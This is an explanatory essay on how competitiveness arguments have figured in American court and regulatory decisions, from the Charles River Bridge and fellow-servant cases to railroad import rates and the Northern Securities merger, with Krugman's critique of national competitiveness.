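# Competitiveness Arguments in Court and Regulatory Decisions on New Technologies

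## What a competitiveness argument is and how to tell whether it changed a decision

A competitiveness argument is a claim that a legal decision should favour a technology or a firm because the country would otherwise fall behind foreign rivals. Companies, trade associations and governments make such claims to judges, regulatory agencies and legislatures, usually when an old rule stands in the way of a new technology, such as a patent law that may not cover living things or a copyright law that predates software trained on books. In the United States, the argument has appeared in disputes over biotechnology, internet platforms, mobile-phone chips and artificial intelligence, and similar arguments date back to the railroads. Other countries have faced many of the same disputes and sometimes decided them the other way.

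Each dispute raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the argument changed the decision, meaning that the outcome would have been different had nobody made it. The second is whether the argument's premise was true, meaning that the predicted loss of industry, investment or leadership would have followed. A judge can accept a false prediction or reject an accurate one, so the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other.

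A competitiveness argument consists of five linked claims: the ruling will raise costs for domestic firms or stop their work; foreign firms will escape the same burden; they will gain a lasting lead; the nation will be worse off as a result; and the decision-maker has the legal authority to consider all this. The claim that foreign firms will escape the burden deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A safety standard for products sold in the United States binds importers as much as domestic makers, so it gives foreign firms no advantage. A rule about how firms make the product can give them one, because a factory abroad can ignore it.

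### Growth, security and competition

In a growth argument, an advocate seeks a favourable decision because the technology will enrich the country, without mentioning a foreign rival. "Cheap transport will open the interior" is a growth argument. It becomes a competitiveness argument if the advocate adds "before the Canadians take the grain trade". One quick way to classify a brief is to remove its references to foreign rivals and check whether the reasoning still holds. If it does, the references were there for emphasis.

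A national security argument concerns the country's ability to defend itself, or the danger that an adversary will gain a weapon or cut off a supply. It can be hard to separate from a competitiveness argument because "leadership" can mean a military advantage or a share of the market. The difference matters in court because judges defer far more to executive officials on defence than on commerce.

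In antitrust law, competition means rivalry among sellers in a market, which the law protects largely for the benefit of buyers. Protecting it can conflict with national competitiveness. If the only two domestic makers of a machine merge, competition between them ends, but their lawyers may defend the merger as the way to build a firm strong enough to compete with foreign ones. That defence draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that firms with market power have good reason to innovate because imitators cannot easily take the rewards. *Antitrust and technological innovation in the US* (Hart, 2001) describes an early American example. In the 1920s Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, praised cooperation among small firms as a way to keep pace technologically with Germany's cartels.

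Tim Wu, in *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, disputes the claim that enforcing antitrust law always handicaps a country. Wu, a law professor at Columbia, compares four American industries. The federal government enforced antitrust law aggressively in computing and telecommunications, suing AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and Intel. It was more lenient in aerospace and cars, letting Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas and never filing the case it had prepared against General Motors. Computing and telecommunications grew faster and gave rise to the software and internet industries, while Boeing, General Motors and Ford still dominate theirs. Four industries are a small sample, and Wu grants that much besides antitrust shaped them. But computing also faced European and Japanese rivals, and the long pursuit of IBM did not let them take over the industry, which is enough to show that enforcement does not always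 handicap a country.

### Whether nations compete

In *Competitiveness*, Paul Krugman (1994), then an economist at MIT, disputed the claim that losing an industry makes a nation poorer. He called the idea that a country's fortunes depend largely on its success in world markets "flatly wrong". A firm that cannot pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but a country does not. The trade balance is also not a country's equivalent of profit, since Mexico ran huge surpluses in the 1980s only because it had debts to pay and nobody would lend to it. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals because they sell next to nothing to each other's workers, whereas the large industrial economies are each other's best customers, so one country's success tends to widen the market for the rest.

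Krugman then tested this with numbers. Real gross national product (GNP) per hour worked measures what Americans produce. Command GNP per hour measures their purchasing power, because it values exports by the imports those exports will buy. If foreign competition were lowering American living standards, purchasing power should grow much more slowly than output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew 1.85 per cent a year and purchasing power grew 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, a period of stagnation and much worry about Japan, the rates were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Growth in purchasing power had slowed by 1.22 percentage points, and slower productivity growth at home accounts for 1.12 of them. He found much the same for Japan and the European Community.

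This sort of arithmetic undermined claims in the popular literature. Lester Thurow, an economist and best-selling author, had blamed a 6 per cent fall in American real wages on trade deficits that pushed a million workers out of manufacturing, where pay was 30 per cent higher. A million workers were under 1 per cent of the workforce. Cutting their pay by 30 per cent would lower the average wage by less than 0.3 per cent, which is less than a twentieth of the fall Thurow wanted to explain.

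An industry can still lose to foreign competitors. In *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, Krugman (1996) recalls telling a prominent intellectual that if foreigners become better at making cars, Americans will lose jobs making cars. It does not follow that the economy as a whole loses jobs. This distinction matters in law because courts and agencies mostly decide about one industry at a time. A company's warning may be right about its own market and still give the judge very little information about national income.

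The most serious reply to Krugman comes from trade theory he helped to build. Some industries have such large economies of scale that the world has room for only a few centres of production, and where those centres settle is partly an accident of history. Seattle makes aircraft because aircraft-making started there and skilled workers and suppliers gathered round it. On this view, a ruling that drives a young industry abroad could do lasting damage, since the industry may never come back. Krugman accepts the mechanism but thinks governments can gain little by exploiting it, and he expects cruder thinkers to use it as cover for protectionism. A review in The New York Review of Books in October 1994 argued that his position really rested on doubt about whether officials can pick the right industries and resist lobbying. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns the competence of governments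 and doesn't rule out lasting loss.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2011), a Washington think tank, replied more bluntly that the United States had lost ten million manufacturing jobs and ranked last of 40 countries and regions in improving its capacity to innovate. Those figures describe a decline but don't show that foreign rivals caused it, which was the point in dispute.

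Better evidence came from a debate about Europe's economy in 2025 and 2026. In *Europe’s Tech Lag*, Krugman supposes that America makes all the world's high technology. If the technology firms compete with one another, their rising productivity lowers prices, and buyers in Europe gain as much as buyers in America. He notes that output per worker grew much faster in California than in the rest of the United States between 1998 and 2024, and that this does not worry Texans. In Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real*, the economist Luis Garicano and a co-author dispute the assumption that competition passes the gains on to buyers through lower prices. Apple keeps margins of around 40 per cent, Americans own about 60 per cent of American shares, and well-paid engineers push up the wages of the hairdressers and waiters around them. Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano add in *The Mismeasurement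 of Europe’s Productivity* that real output per hour has grown 1.93 per cent a year in the United States over three decades and 0.85 per cent in France.

In *Europe Versus America*, Krugman agrees with his critics that America leads in technology and that its measured productivity has grown faster. They disagree about how much of that lead reaches the incomes of ordinary Americans. Krugman argues that when output is valued at each year's own prices, income per head in the euro area has not fallen further behind America's. His critics reply that changing the prices every year hides the extra volume America produced. Their strongest point seems to be the one about profit margins, because Krugman's thought experiment depends on competition among technology firms, and he accepts that big profits would weaken it.

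Another reply appeals to national power instead of living standards. The same 1994 review argued that a country that wants to lead in world affairs has to outpace others, because poor countries do not lead. Krugman had already conceded that growth brings political rank, and by May 2026 he had gone further. AlterNet's *US allies facing dire threat MAGA isn’t telling you about* reported a column in which he wrote that Europe's risk of losing access to strategic technologies was "now very real". This is a national security argument, so an advocate who falls back on it should provide evidence about adversaries and supplies.

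### Where the argument can enter a decision

Unlike legislatures, judges and agencies need a legal basis for weighing foreign competition, and the clearest basis is the wording of a statute. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to bar imports that infringe American patents. Before doing so, the commission must consider the effect on "competitive conditions in the United States economy" and on domestic production of similar goods. Most statutes are less explicit, so advocates appeal to general purposes instead. For example, the Constitution allows Congress to grant patents and copyrights "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", which supports an argument about economic growth better than one about foreign competition.

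A firm has more opportunity to argue competitiveness once a court has found that it broke the law and must choose a remedy. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who wants one must show, among other things, that it would not harm the public interest. A firm that has lost on the law can therefore raise foreign competition again. It can do so once more if it asks for a stay, which suspends an order while a higher court hears the appeal, because judges weigh the public interest then too.

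An agency's freedom to consider competitiveness depends on its mandate. The Federal Communications Commission grants licences according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a standard broad enough to let it consider almost any economic forecast. An agency responsible only for safety has much less freedom to do so.

Someone who is not a party to a case can also make the argument in court by filing an amicus brief. The US Justice Department can file a statement of interest under 28 U.S.C. § 517, giving the government's view even in a case to which it is not a party. Neither filing binds the judge. The weight of a government filing depends on its subject. Judges defer heavily to the executive on foreign affairs and defence, but since *Loper Bright* (2024) they must decide for themselves what an ordinary statute means, even where an agency's reading is reasonable. Officials therefore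 have a reason to present a loss of market share as a threat to national security.

A judge grants summary judgment, a ruling without trial, when the facts that matter are not in dispute. Forecasts about foreign competition are nearly always disputed, so a party that rests its motion on one gives its opponent grounds to argue that the case needs a trial. Lawyers can avoid this problem by offering the forecast as background to the legal question, where no one will cross-examine the person who made it.

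### Tracing the effect

Four questions help in judging whether the argument changed a decision:

1. Did anyone make the argument, and who?
2. Did the decision-maker mention it?
3. Did the outcome match it?
4. Does a comparison suggest that the outcome would otherwise have been different?

The comparison may be with a similar case in which nobody made the argument, with another country, or with the same country before and after.

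A decision may mention competitiveness without having been changed by it, because officials use the argument to justify choices they have made on other grounds. Krugman gives the example of President Clinton, who in 1993 presented a package of tax rises and spending cuts as a way to compete in world markets, when the real case for it was that the deficit was slowly holding back investment. The argument may also have influenced a decision that never mentions it. Hart points out that ideas reach judges and officials through their education, the economists they hire and the press, so the argument may have shaped their thinking long before anyone filed a brief.

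Suppose a town sues a company over the noise of its delivery drones. The company's trade association files a brief warning that a ruling for the town would hand the industry to China. The judge dismisses the suit on the ground that only the federal government may regulate flight paths, and adds at the end of the opinion that losing this industry would hurt the country. A month earlier, another judge in the same state dismissed a nearly identical suit on the same ground, and nobody in that case had mentioned China. The company most likely won because towns cannot regulate flight paths, even though the judge mentioned the trade association's argument and ruled the way it wanted. If the earlier town had won, the brief would look more important, although two judges can differ for unrelated reasons.

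Real cases rarely come in such pairs. Other countries have different statutes, and a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed in between. Hart observes that anyone assessing the effects of antitrust policy must compare what happened with "a counterfactual that can always be contested", and the same is true of assessing the effects of a competitiveness argument. Usually one can only judge how likely it is that the argument changed the decision.

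Checking whether the premise is true requires different cases, where the decision went against the argument, either at home or in a country that faced the same choice and ruled the other way. The drone makers predicted a loss if the town won. The town lost, so nothing that happened afterwards can show whether they were right.

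## Railroad charters and accident liability in nineteenth-century America

Disputes over railroads and steam engines reached American courts in the 1830s, when judges still relied largely on English precedents. Owners of older bridges and roads argued that their charters protected them from newer competitors, and people hurt by the new machines sought compensation. In deciding these suits, judges wrote openly about progress and prosperity but said much less about other countries.

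### A second bridge over the Charles River

In the 1640s the Massachusetts colony gave Harvard College the income from the ferry between Boston and Charlestown. In 1785 the state legislature chartered a company to replace the ferry with a bridge. The company could collect tolls for forty years, paying Harvard £200 a year, and then had to surrender the bridge to the state. In 1792 the legislature authorised another bridge a mile or two away and extended the company's charter to seventy years, as a reward for the risk it had taken. In 1828 the legislature chartered the Warren Bridge, whose Charlestown end was 16 rods (about 80 metres) from that of the old bridge. The Warren company could charge tolls only until it had recovered its costs, and for six years at most. By the time the Supreme Court decided the case, the new bridge was free and hardly anyone had a reason to pay at the old one.

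The old company sued under the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. Its charter was a contract, and its lawyers argued that the state had implicitly promised not to let anyone else build on the same line of travel. The highest court in Massachusetts split evenly. According to *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge Company*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the Jacksonian Democrats on that court supported the state and the Whigs opposed it. The judges dismissed the suit so that the company could appeal.

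In *Proprietors of the Charles River Bridge v. Proprietors of the Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled for the new bridge. He began with an English rule that courts read any ambiguity in a public grant against the company and in favour of the public. Under that rule, an English canal company had lost its claim to tolls from coal boats that used one level of its canal without passing a lock, because the statute mentioned only locks. The Charles River Bridge company's Massachusetts charter did not mention other bridges. The 1792 act that extended the charter by thirty years also authorised a competing bridge, so the company had accepted the extension from a legislature that was openly using the power it now disputed. For forty or fifty years, newer turnpikes, and more recently some railroads, had drawn traffic away from older turnpikes without any of the older companies alleging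 a broken contract.

Taney turned to consequences only after this. If the Court found an implied promise in this charter, he wrote, it would have to find one in every turnpike charter, and the old companies would soon be "awakening from their sleep" and demanding the removal of whatever had replaced them. Millions invested in railroads and canals would be at risk. Americans would have to wait for the turnpike owners' consent before they could benefit from improvements already enriching "every other part of the civilized world".

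That phrase is the closest Taney came to a competitiveness argument. He used other countries to show what Americans would miss, and did not suggest that those countries would take American trade or gain a lasting lead. His reasoning does not depend on the phrase, so his argument is about growth, with other countries as an illustration. He also compared legal doctrine, and thought it would be a "singular spectacle" for American courts to enlarge corporate monopolies while English courts were restraining them.

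Justice Joseph Story, dissenting, used economic growth to argue for the opposite result. He argued that nobody would risk capital on a bridge if the state could destroy its income as soon as it succeeded. The Massachusetts legislature had already needed to promise exclusive rights expressly to get a railroad built. Story also denied that his reading endangered other projects. A new road between different towns could take some of an old road's traffic without breaking any promise, and if the public needed a second bridge on the same spot, the state could build one and compensate the old owners. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether taxpayers should pay for improvement, as they would have under Story's rule, or the old bridge's shareholders, as they did under Taney's.

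Taney's warning also went beyond what the judges he was answering had argued. Isaac Parker, the Massachusetts chief justice who had sided with the company on compensation, conceded that canals and railroads could lawfully destroy the value of a turnpike. He would have required compensation only when the state chartered a second facility of the same kind. The Court could therefore have adopted Parker's reasoning and ruled for the old bridge without affecting the railroads.

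The prospect of growth probably affected the outcome, because Taney based his rule of interpretation on the government's duty to promote "the happiness and prosperity of the community". The reference to other countries probably had no effect. Of the rival predictions, only Story's, that the ruling would frighten investors, could be tested, because his side lost. Investors were not frightened off. American railroads grew from roughly 1,500 miles in 1837 to about 30,000 in 1860, and companies that wanted exclusive rights were free to bargain for them expressly. It remains unknown whether a ruling for the old bridge would have stopped the country's transport from improving, as Taney feared.

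### Injured workers, burnt houses and an exploding boiler

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road at two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. On 30 October 1837 his engine ran off the track at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position. A wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. Had the victim been a stranger, the railroad would have had to pay, because employers answer to outsiders for the carelessness of their staff. Farwell asked for the same protection. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, refused him. (Shaw owes most of his present fame to his son-in-law, Herman Melville, as Friedman, in *Work Accidents*, points out.)

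In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Shaw reasoned that a worker's rights against an employer come from their contract. Farwell's contract contained no promise to compensate him for a colleague's mistake, and Shaw declined to imply one. In his view, a worker knows the ordinary dangers of the job, and the law presumes that his wages already include something for them. Shaw also argued that denying damages would improve safety, because employees can watch one another, report a careless colleague and resign if nothing changes, and will do this more diligently if they cannot recover from the employer. The resulting fellow-servant rule left the loss with Farwell. He could at best sue the colleague at fault, Whitcomb, who was unlikely to be able to pay.

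Farwell's lawyers replied to the safety argument that an engineer on a moving train cannot supervise a switchman miles down the line. Shaw answered that courts could never say where one department of a business ends and another begins, since two men at different fires in a blacksmith's shop may work independently while men hundreds of feet apart in a ropewalk make the same rope. That explains why he wanted a single rule for everyone, but it does not answer the objection that distant workers cannot supervise each other, and Shaw relied on the employment contract instead.

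He said nothing about encouraging railroads. He also reaffirmed that carriers owed their passengers the strictest care, a costly duty for railroads, and left open whether an employer might be liable for a defective engine.

In July 1854, a badly managed or defective New York Central engine set fire to the company's woodshed in Syracuse. The fire spread and destroyed Ryan's house, 130 feet away, and several others. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866), Hunt held that the railroad owed Ryan nothing even if it had been careless. He reasoned that a negligent person pays only for the immediate results of the negligence, and that the damage to the second building was remote because the spread of a fire depends on wind, heat and building materials that nobody controls. This was an odd line to draw, because the railroad would have been liable if the engine's sparks had landed directly on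 Ryan's house. Since they landed on a shed first, Ryan bore the loss, or his insurer did if he had one.

Hunt worried mainly about the size of the claims. If the owner of house B could sue, so could the owners of every house down to Z, and no private fortune could cover them. He wrote that such liability would be "the destruction of all civilized society". Each owner could insure his own house but had no insurable interest in his neighbour's. The rule protected careless householders as much as railroads, and Hunt's examples came mostly from ordinary city life. One was the fire that began when a workman at the Harper publishing house threw a lighted match into a vat of solvent. The Harpers were rich and other buildings burned, but Hunt knew of no neighbour who had sued.

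The same court narrowed its *Ryan* rule six years later, when it held a railroad liable for a fire that spread onto adjoining land in *Webb v. R., W. & O.R.R. Co.* (1872). Judge Folger thought such liability "certainly is not a novel proposition". Massachusetts had gone further in 1840 with a statute that made railroads pay for fires from their engines without proof of carelessness. In 1847 Shaw, the judge who had ruled against Farwell, applied that statute to a house that caught fire from a burning shop. Ryan later lost his case on nearly the same sequence of events.

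In the third accident case, *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler at the Saratoga Paper Company exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's property. Losee argued that the boiler's owners should pay even if they had not been careless, as they would for any other trespass. Earl rejected this with the plainest growth argument of the period: "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." He reasoned that a landowner who suffers an accidental injury is compensated by the general good these things produce and by his own right to install the same machinery. In practice the exchange was uneven, because most neighbours of a paper mill would never own a boiler.

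*Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English decision, favoured Losee. The House of Lords had made the owners of a reservoir pay for flooding a neighbour's mine, though they had not been at fault, because anyone who collects something dangerous on his land keeps it at his peril. Earl replied that American law was different, citing decisions on burst dams, steamboat sparks and runaway fires in which the victim had to prove negligence.

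This rule made accident victims bear losses that nobody's carelessness had caused. Losee himself fared better than the opinion's reputation suggests, because the jury had found the paper company negligent. It cleared only the two men he had also sued, and Earl upheld the judgment in their favor.

### Whether judges subsidised industry

*The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977), by the Harvard legal historian Morton Horwitz, gives the best-known explanation of this body of law. Horwitz argued that the older common law generally made people pay for the harm they caused, whether or not they were at fault, and that nineteenth-century judges replaced that rule with negligence to "create immunities from legal liability" for businesses developing the country. In his account, this was in effect a subsidy to industry, paid by the people it injured, and it drew less political opposition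 than a tax would have. The reasoning in *Losee* fits his thesis so closely that readers can easily take the case as proof, though his book covers only the period up to 1860.

The thesis depends on what the older law was, and the opinions give some reason to doubt it. Earl cited *Clark v. Foot*, an 1811 New York decision under which a man who lawfully burned his own field was liable to his neighbour for an escaped fire only if he had been careless. New York had no railroads then, so the judges could not have been protecting them. Shaw and Hunt both remarked that nobody had ever won the kind of claim before them. Judges who want to refuse a claim have a motive for calling it new, so their remarks are weak evidence, but if they were right, there was no established liability for them to take away.

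Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, tested the thesis by reading large numbers of cases rather than the famous few. *Tort Law and the Economy in Nineteenth Century America* (1981) covers the century's appellate accident decisions in New Hampshire and California, and a later article added Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina. If judges were subsidising industry, railroads and factories should have won appeals on doctrines built to protect them. Schwartz found instead that courts held these companies to demanding standards of care and left most negligence disputes to juries. Injured employees fared worse, as one would expect under the fellow-servant rule. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials on accident law, cites his work as a rejection of the claim that courts favoured major industries. It also cites Peter Karsten's *Heart Versus Head* (1997), which found that negligence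 plaintiffs faced no new "roadblocks and hurdles" in the period.

New Hampshire shows why the outcomes of cases are better evidence of whether courts favoured industry than quotations from judges. In 1873 Charles Doe, a judge on the state's highest court, rejected the *Rylands* rule as a penalty on careful efforts to rise above barbarism, language at least as friendly to industry as Earl's. Yet Schwartz found no general bias toward industry in the state's decisions.

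His sample excludes New York and Massachusetts, so it can show that *Farwell* and *Ryan* were untypical but not what motivated the judges who wrote them. It also consists only of appeals. Historians who worked from trial-court records objected that most injured people never got that far, because procedure discouraged claims and victims expected little from the law. If few victims sued, a company could avoid paying even under a rule that favored them.

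Later scholars have mostly accepted Schwartz's account, with some qualifications. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, concludes that he read most of the record correctly but that the principle of paying for fault was less robust than he believed. The economist Jenny Wahl, in *Twice-Told Tales*, asks whether the law was transformed before 1860 and whether redistribution is the best explanation of what happened. The courts' motives remain the hardest question to settle. The legal historian G. Edward White, interviewed for Legal History Blog's *Ted White Q on Capitalism and Tort Law* (2012), called the link between accident law and expanding commerce "a bit of a chicken-and-egg issue". More trade and travel meant more accidents between strangers, and courts would have needed a fuller law of negligence whether or not they wished to help business.

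On this evidence, the subsidy thesis is too broad. It holds up best for workplace injuries, where the fellow-servant rule moved a large cost of industrial growth onto employees, whatever Shaw intended.

### Foreign rivals in the opinions

None of these judges warned that a ruling would cause an industry to be lost to foreigners. All four leading opinions treat England as a source of legal rules. Taney and Shaw followed those rules, Earl declined to, and Hunt admitted that he could not reconcile some of the English authorities with his own view.

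The absence of arguments about foreign competition is easy to understand. A railroad between Boston and Worcester did not compete with one in Manchester, and its owners could not move it abroad. Manufacturers did have British rivals, but they took their complaints to Congress, where they could ask for a tariff. Foreign trade became prominent in railroad law only later, in disputes over the rates that railroads charged on imported goods.

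A competitiveness argument would also have fitted the facts badly. Shaw relied on an English case of 1837 that had already given employers there a defence much like the one he recognised, so his rule gave American railroads no advantage over them. After *Rylands*, Britain, the world's leading industrial power, had the stricter law on dangerous structures. Earl could have called this an opportunity for American manufacturers, but he treated it purely as a doctrinal mistake. Britain again moved first in 1897, when Parliament gave many injured workers compensation without proof of fault. American states began to follow in earnest around 1911.

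This history has since entered the debate over AI. *The Hidden Legal Engine of Progress* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, traces a line "from Railroads to AI". It claims that in the early republic it was unclear whether competition was legal, because companies could enforce monopoly charters against newcomers and merchants could sue new rivals in their area.

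Courts could enforce a charter that expressly granted exclusive rights. *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* raised the question of whether a charter without such words had the same effect, and Taney remarked that no company had made that claim before. The old bridge's lawyers cited precedents, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case, that protected people who held a ferry, fair or market by royal grant or ancient custom. Ordinary traders had no general right to be protected from competition. As early as 1410, an English court rejected a suit by two Gloucester schoolmasters against a newcomer who took their pupils by charging less.

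## Railroad import rates and the Northern Securities merger

By the 1890s some American railroads had foreign rivals. A San Francisco merchant who bought shoes in London could ship them all the way by sea, usually on a British vessel, or by steamer to New Orleans and then by train across the Southwest. The Texas and Pacific Railway cut its rates to win that freight but charged American shoemakers full price for the same train journey. In the resulting dispute, the railway persuaded the Supreme Court that federal regulators had to consider competition from ocean shipping.

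### Shoes from Liverpool

Justice John Marshall Harlan listed the shipping prices in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1896). Sending a hundred pounds of shoes from New Orleans to San Francisco cost $3.70, while sending the same weight from Liverpool through New Orleans, over the same track, cost $1.07, including the ocean crossing. For books and clothing, the prices were $2.88 and $1.07.

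The railway said competition from ships left it no choice. Sailing ships carried cheap, heavy goods around Cape Horn, and steamers carried others to Panama, where a railroad took them across the isthmus. These routes set the price of shipping from England to California, and a railway that charged more would get none of the freight. Its share of the $1.07 was still worth having because it had empty cars to fill eight months of the year. The company also argued that New Orleans lost nothing, since the San Francisco buyers ordered directly from European sellers and would not have bought in New Orleans anyway. The regulators did not dispute these facts.

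The case concerned the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate railroads. Section 2 barred railroads from charging one customer more than another for the same service "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Section 3 barred any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, a place or a type of goods. The main question was whether competition from ships sailing around Cape Horn counted as one of the "circumstances".

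In March 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), on its own initiative and without a hearing, ordered railroads to charge imports the ordinary inland rate. Some ignored the order, and merchants' associations in New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco complained. On 29 January 1891 the commission ordered the Texas and Pacific and several other railroads to stop charging imports lower rates. It reasoned that Congress had regulated the journey inland from an American port but not the ocean voyage. Imports had already benefited from cheap ocean transport by the time they landed, and from there on foreign and American shoes were the same freight. The commission concluded that only Congress could make an exception.

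The commission also pointed out that American manufacturers were competing with foreign ones for customers in the interior, and that equal rates protected their chance to compete. This was closer to a competitiveness argument than anything the railway had said. The railway was worried about British shipowners and the commission about British manufacturers. A ruling that helped an American railroad compete with British ships would also help British factories compete with American ones.

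Justice George Shiras, writing for the Court, held that the commission had misread the Act. Words such as "undue" and "unreasonable" allow some differences in price, and nobody can tell which differences are unreasonable without looking at the reasons for them, of which competition was an obvious one. English judges had already taken this view of the English statute on which Congress modelled section 3. In an 1892 case they let a railway charge two ironworks less per mile than a third because the two could have sent their iron by another line. Shiras also thought the commission had considered only merchants and manufacturers near the ports, and should also have weighed the interests of the railway and of consumers who got cheaper goods. He rejected the point about American manufacturers because Congress dealt with foreign competition in the tariff laws and had not written the 1887 Act to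 reinforce them.

He left the commission to decide, as a question of fact, whether $1.07 was fair when Americans paid $3.70. The commission had erred by refusing to hear the railway's explanation.

Shiras cited evidence of what the 1889 order had already done. The Illinois Central obeyed it and stopped carrying imports altogether. The Pennsylvania Railroad obeyed it, lost a good deal of its import business, and warned that a permanent rule would close every steamship line serving Baltimore and Philadelphia. Such evidence is rare because it concerns companies that had followed the rule they complained about. But the Illinois Central said it could not match "competing lines", which were other American railroads that had ignored the order, so its lost freight probably went to them. If every railroad had obeyed, the Illinois Central would not have had this disadvantage. A rule that all American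 railroads followed would have sent business to foreigners only on routes such as the one to San Francisco, where ships could carry the goods the whole way.

Three justices dissented. Harlan, joined by Henry Brown, asked whether any Congress would have passed a clause openly allowing railroads to charge more for American goods than for European ones. He imagined an American and a European with a through ticket from Liverpool paying different fares for the same train from New Orleans. On the majority's reading, he wrote, Congress should have called the law an act to regulate commerce "to the injury of American interests". Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote separately that only competition within a railway's own territory counted.

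Harlan also denied that consumers in San Francisco gained anything, since they did not care whether their goods came by rail or by sea. This weakens his case, because if the shoes would have reached San Francisco by sea at much the same price, American shoemakers there would have faced the same competition without the railway, and the commission's order protected nobody. His argument was stronger for Denver and the towns along the Missouri River, where the commission found that the competition came from American lines running inland from the Atlantic. British ships could not reach Denver, so a low import rate gave foreign goods an advantage that an American rule could have removed.

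Foreign competition clearly changed this decision. The railway admitted charging different prices and attributed them to competition from the sea. Railroads continued to offer lower rates for imports, and Congress never banned the practice. The Merchant Marine Act of 1920 would have reserved such rates for goods carried in American ships, but the ICC suspended that provision and it never took lasting effect.

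### Two lines to Puget Sound

On 30 March 1896, the day it decided the import-rate case, the Supreme Court also stopped James J. Hill, who ran the Great Northern Railway, from taking control of the Northern Pacific, a competitor with a roughly parallel line from Minnesota to Puget Sound. Attorney General Philander Knox later recounted the episode in his *Oral Argument of the Attorney-General for the United States* (1903). After the Northern Pacific went bankrupt, Hill's company offered to guarantee its new bonds in return for half its stock. The Court held that Minnesota law forbade one railroad to control a parallel one. The banker J. P. Morgan then reorganised the Northern Pacific and kept its stock for five years in a trust that he headed. Morgan had already assured Hill that, if the purchase failed, they could run the two railroads in harmony.

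In 1901 the two companies jointly bought the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, an 8,000-mile system that linked them to Chicago and the Midwest. The financiers behind the Union Pacific, a rival line to the south, asked for a share of the purchase. Hill refused, so they began buying the Northern Pacific itself. The struggle drove Northern Pacific stock to $1,000 a share on 9 May 1901 and set off a stock market panic. The two sides settled, and that November Hill, Morgan and their associates chartered a New Jersey holding company, the Northern Securities Company, with $400 million in capital. It soon owned about 96 per cent of the Northern Pacific and 76 per cent of the Great Northern.

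The federal government sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, which outlaws "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the states or with foreign nations.

Hill publicly defended the merger largely as a way to build trade with Asia. His trains carried lumber east from the Pacific coast and came back with too little freight. He wanted to fill the westbound trains with cotton, flour and steel for Japan and China, at rates low enough to beat European manufacturers who shipped through the Suez Canal. The Burlington gave him access to the cotton, the grain and the factories. A holding company would make the plan last, because merchants would not build up trade across the Pacific if a hostile owner could take over one of the railroads and raise the rates. Hill testified for the defence in St Paul, and his evidence fills about eighty pages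 of the printed record, the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Northern Securities Company v. The United States* (1903).

Hill used this as a competitiveness argument, since the trade would otherwise go to Europeans. His company's lawyers argued more generally to the Supreme Court that the merger was a combination "formed in aid of commerce" that had enlarged trade, according to the summary of their argument that FindLaw prints with the opinions. That is a growth argument, because it leaves out the European rivals.

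Neither version explained why the trade needed the holding company. The Great Northern already reached the Pacific and had worked with a Japanese steamship line since 1896. The Burlington supplied the cargo, and the court's order did not undo the purchase of the Burlington. The holding company added protection against a takeover, and the buyers Hill feared were Americans.

Knox used the defendants' own testimony to make this point. Morgan had testified that he wanted a company with so much capital "that nobody could ever buy it". Hill had testified that if a company with larger interests elsewhere controlled the Northern Pacific, the railroad's growth "would be restricted". Knox replied that putting competing railroads under one owner created exactly this danger. He also recalled that lawyers had predicted commercial disaster in two earlier railroad cases under the Sherman Act, and that years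 of prosperity had followed the government's victories. That prosperity shows that the predicted disaster did not happen, but the rulings could still have done some harm.

### The public benefits in court

Four federal circuit judges heard the case first and ruled for the government in April 1903. In *United States v. Northern Securities Co.*, Thayer (1903) wrote that the defence had argued "with great zeal and ability" that the merger would benefit the public. He was willing to suppose that it might, and that it might be a necessary first step in "great designs" of inestimable value to the country, but the court would "neither affirm nor deny" either claim. Some of these questions were matters of public policy that only Congress could settle. The judges had to decide whether the combination gave one owner the power to suppress competition between parallel railroads, and they found with little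 hesitation that it did.

The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling by five votes to four in March 1904. Harlan, writing the main opinion for himself and three others, held that Congress had chosen competition as the rule for interstate and foreign commerce, and that whether this was wise was an economic question the Court did not need to consider. He also doubted the warnings, writing that monopolies "habitually" predicted ruin when legislatures tried to restrain them and that the predictions in earlier cases under the Act had not come true. But even if the Court shared the defendants' "gloomy forebodings", he wrote, it would still have to enforce a valid statute.

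Justice David Brewer cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought the Act reached only unreasonable restraints, which might have let Hill argue that his plans for Asia made the merger reasonable. But Brewer found it unreasonable because a single railroad was already close to a monopoly in its own area, and the merger enlarged that monopoly. He added that if the law allowed it, a few men could use holding companies to control every railroad in the country.

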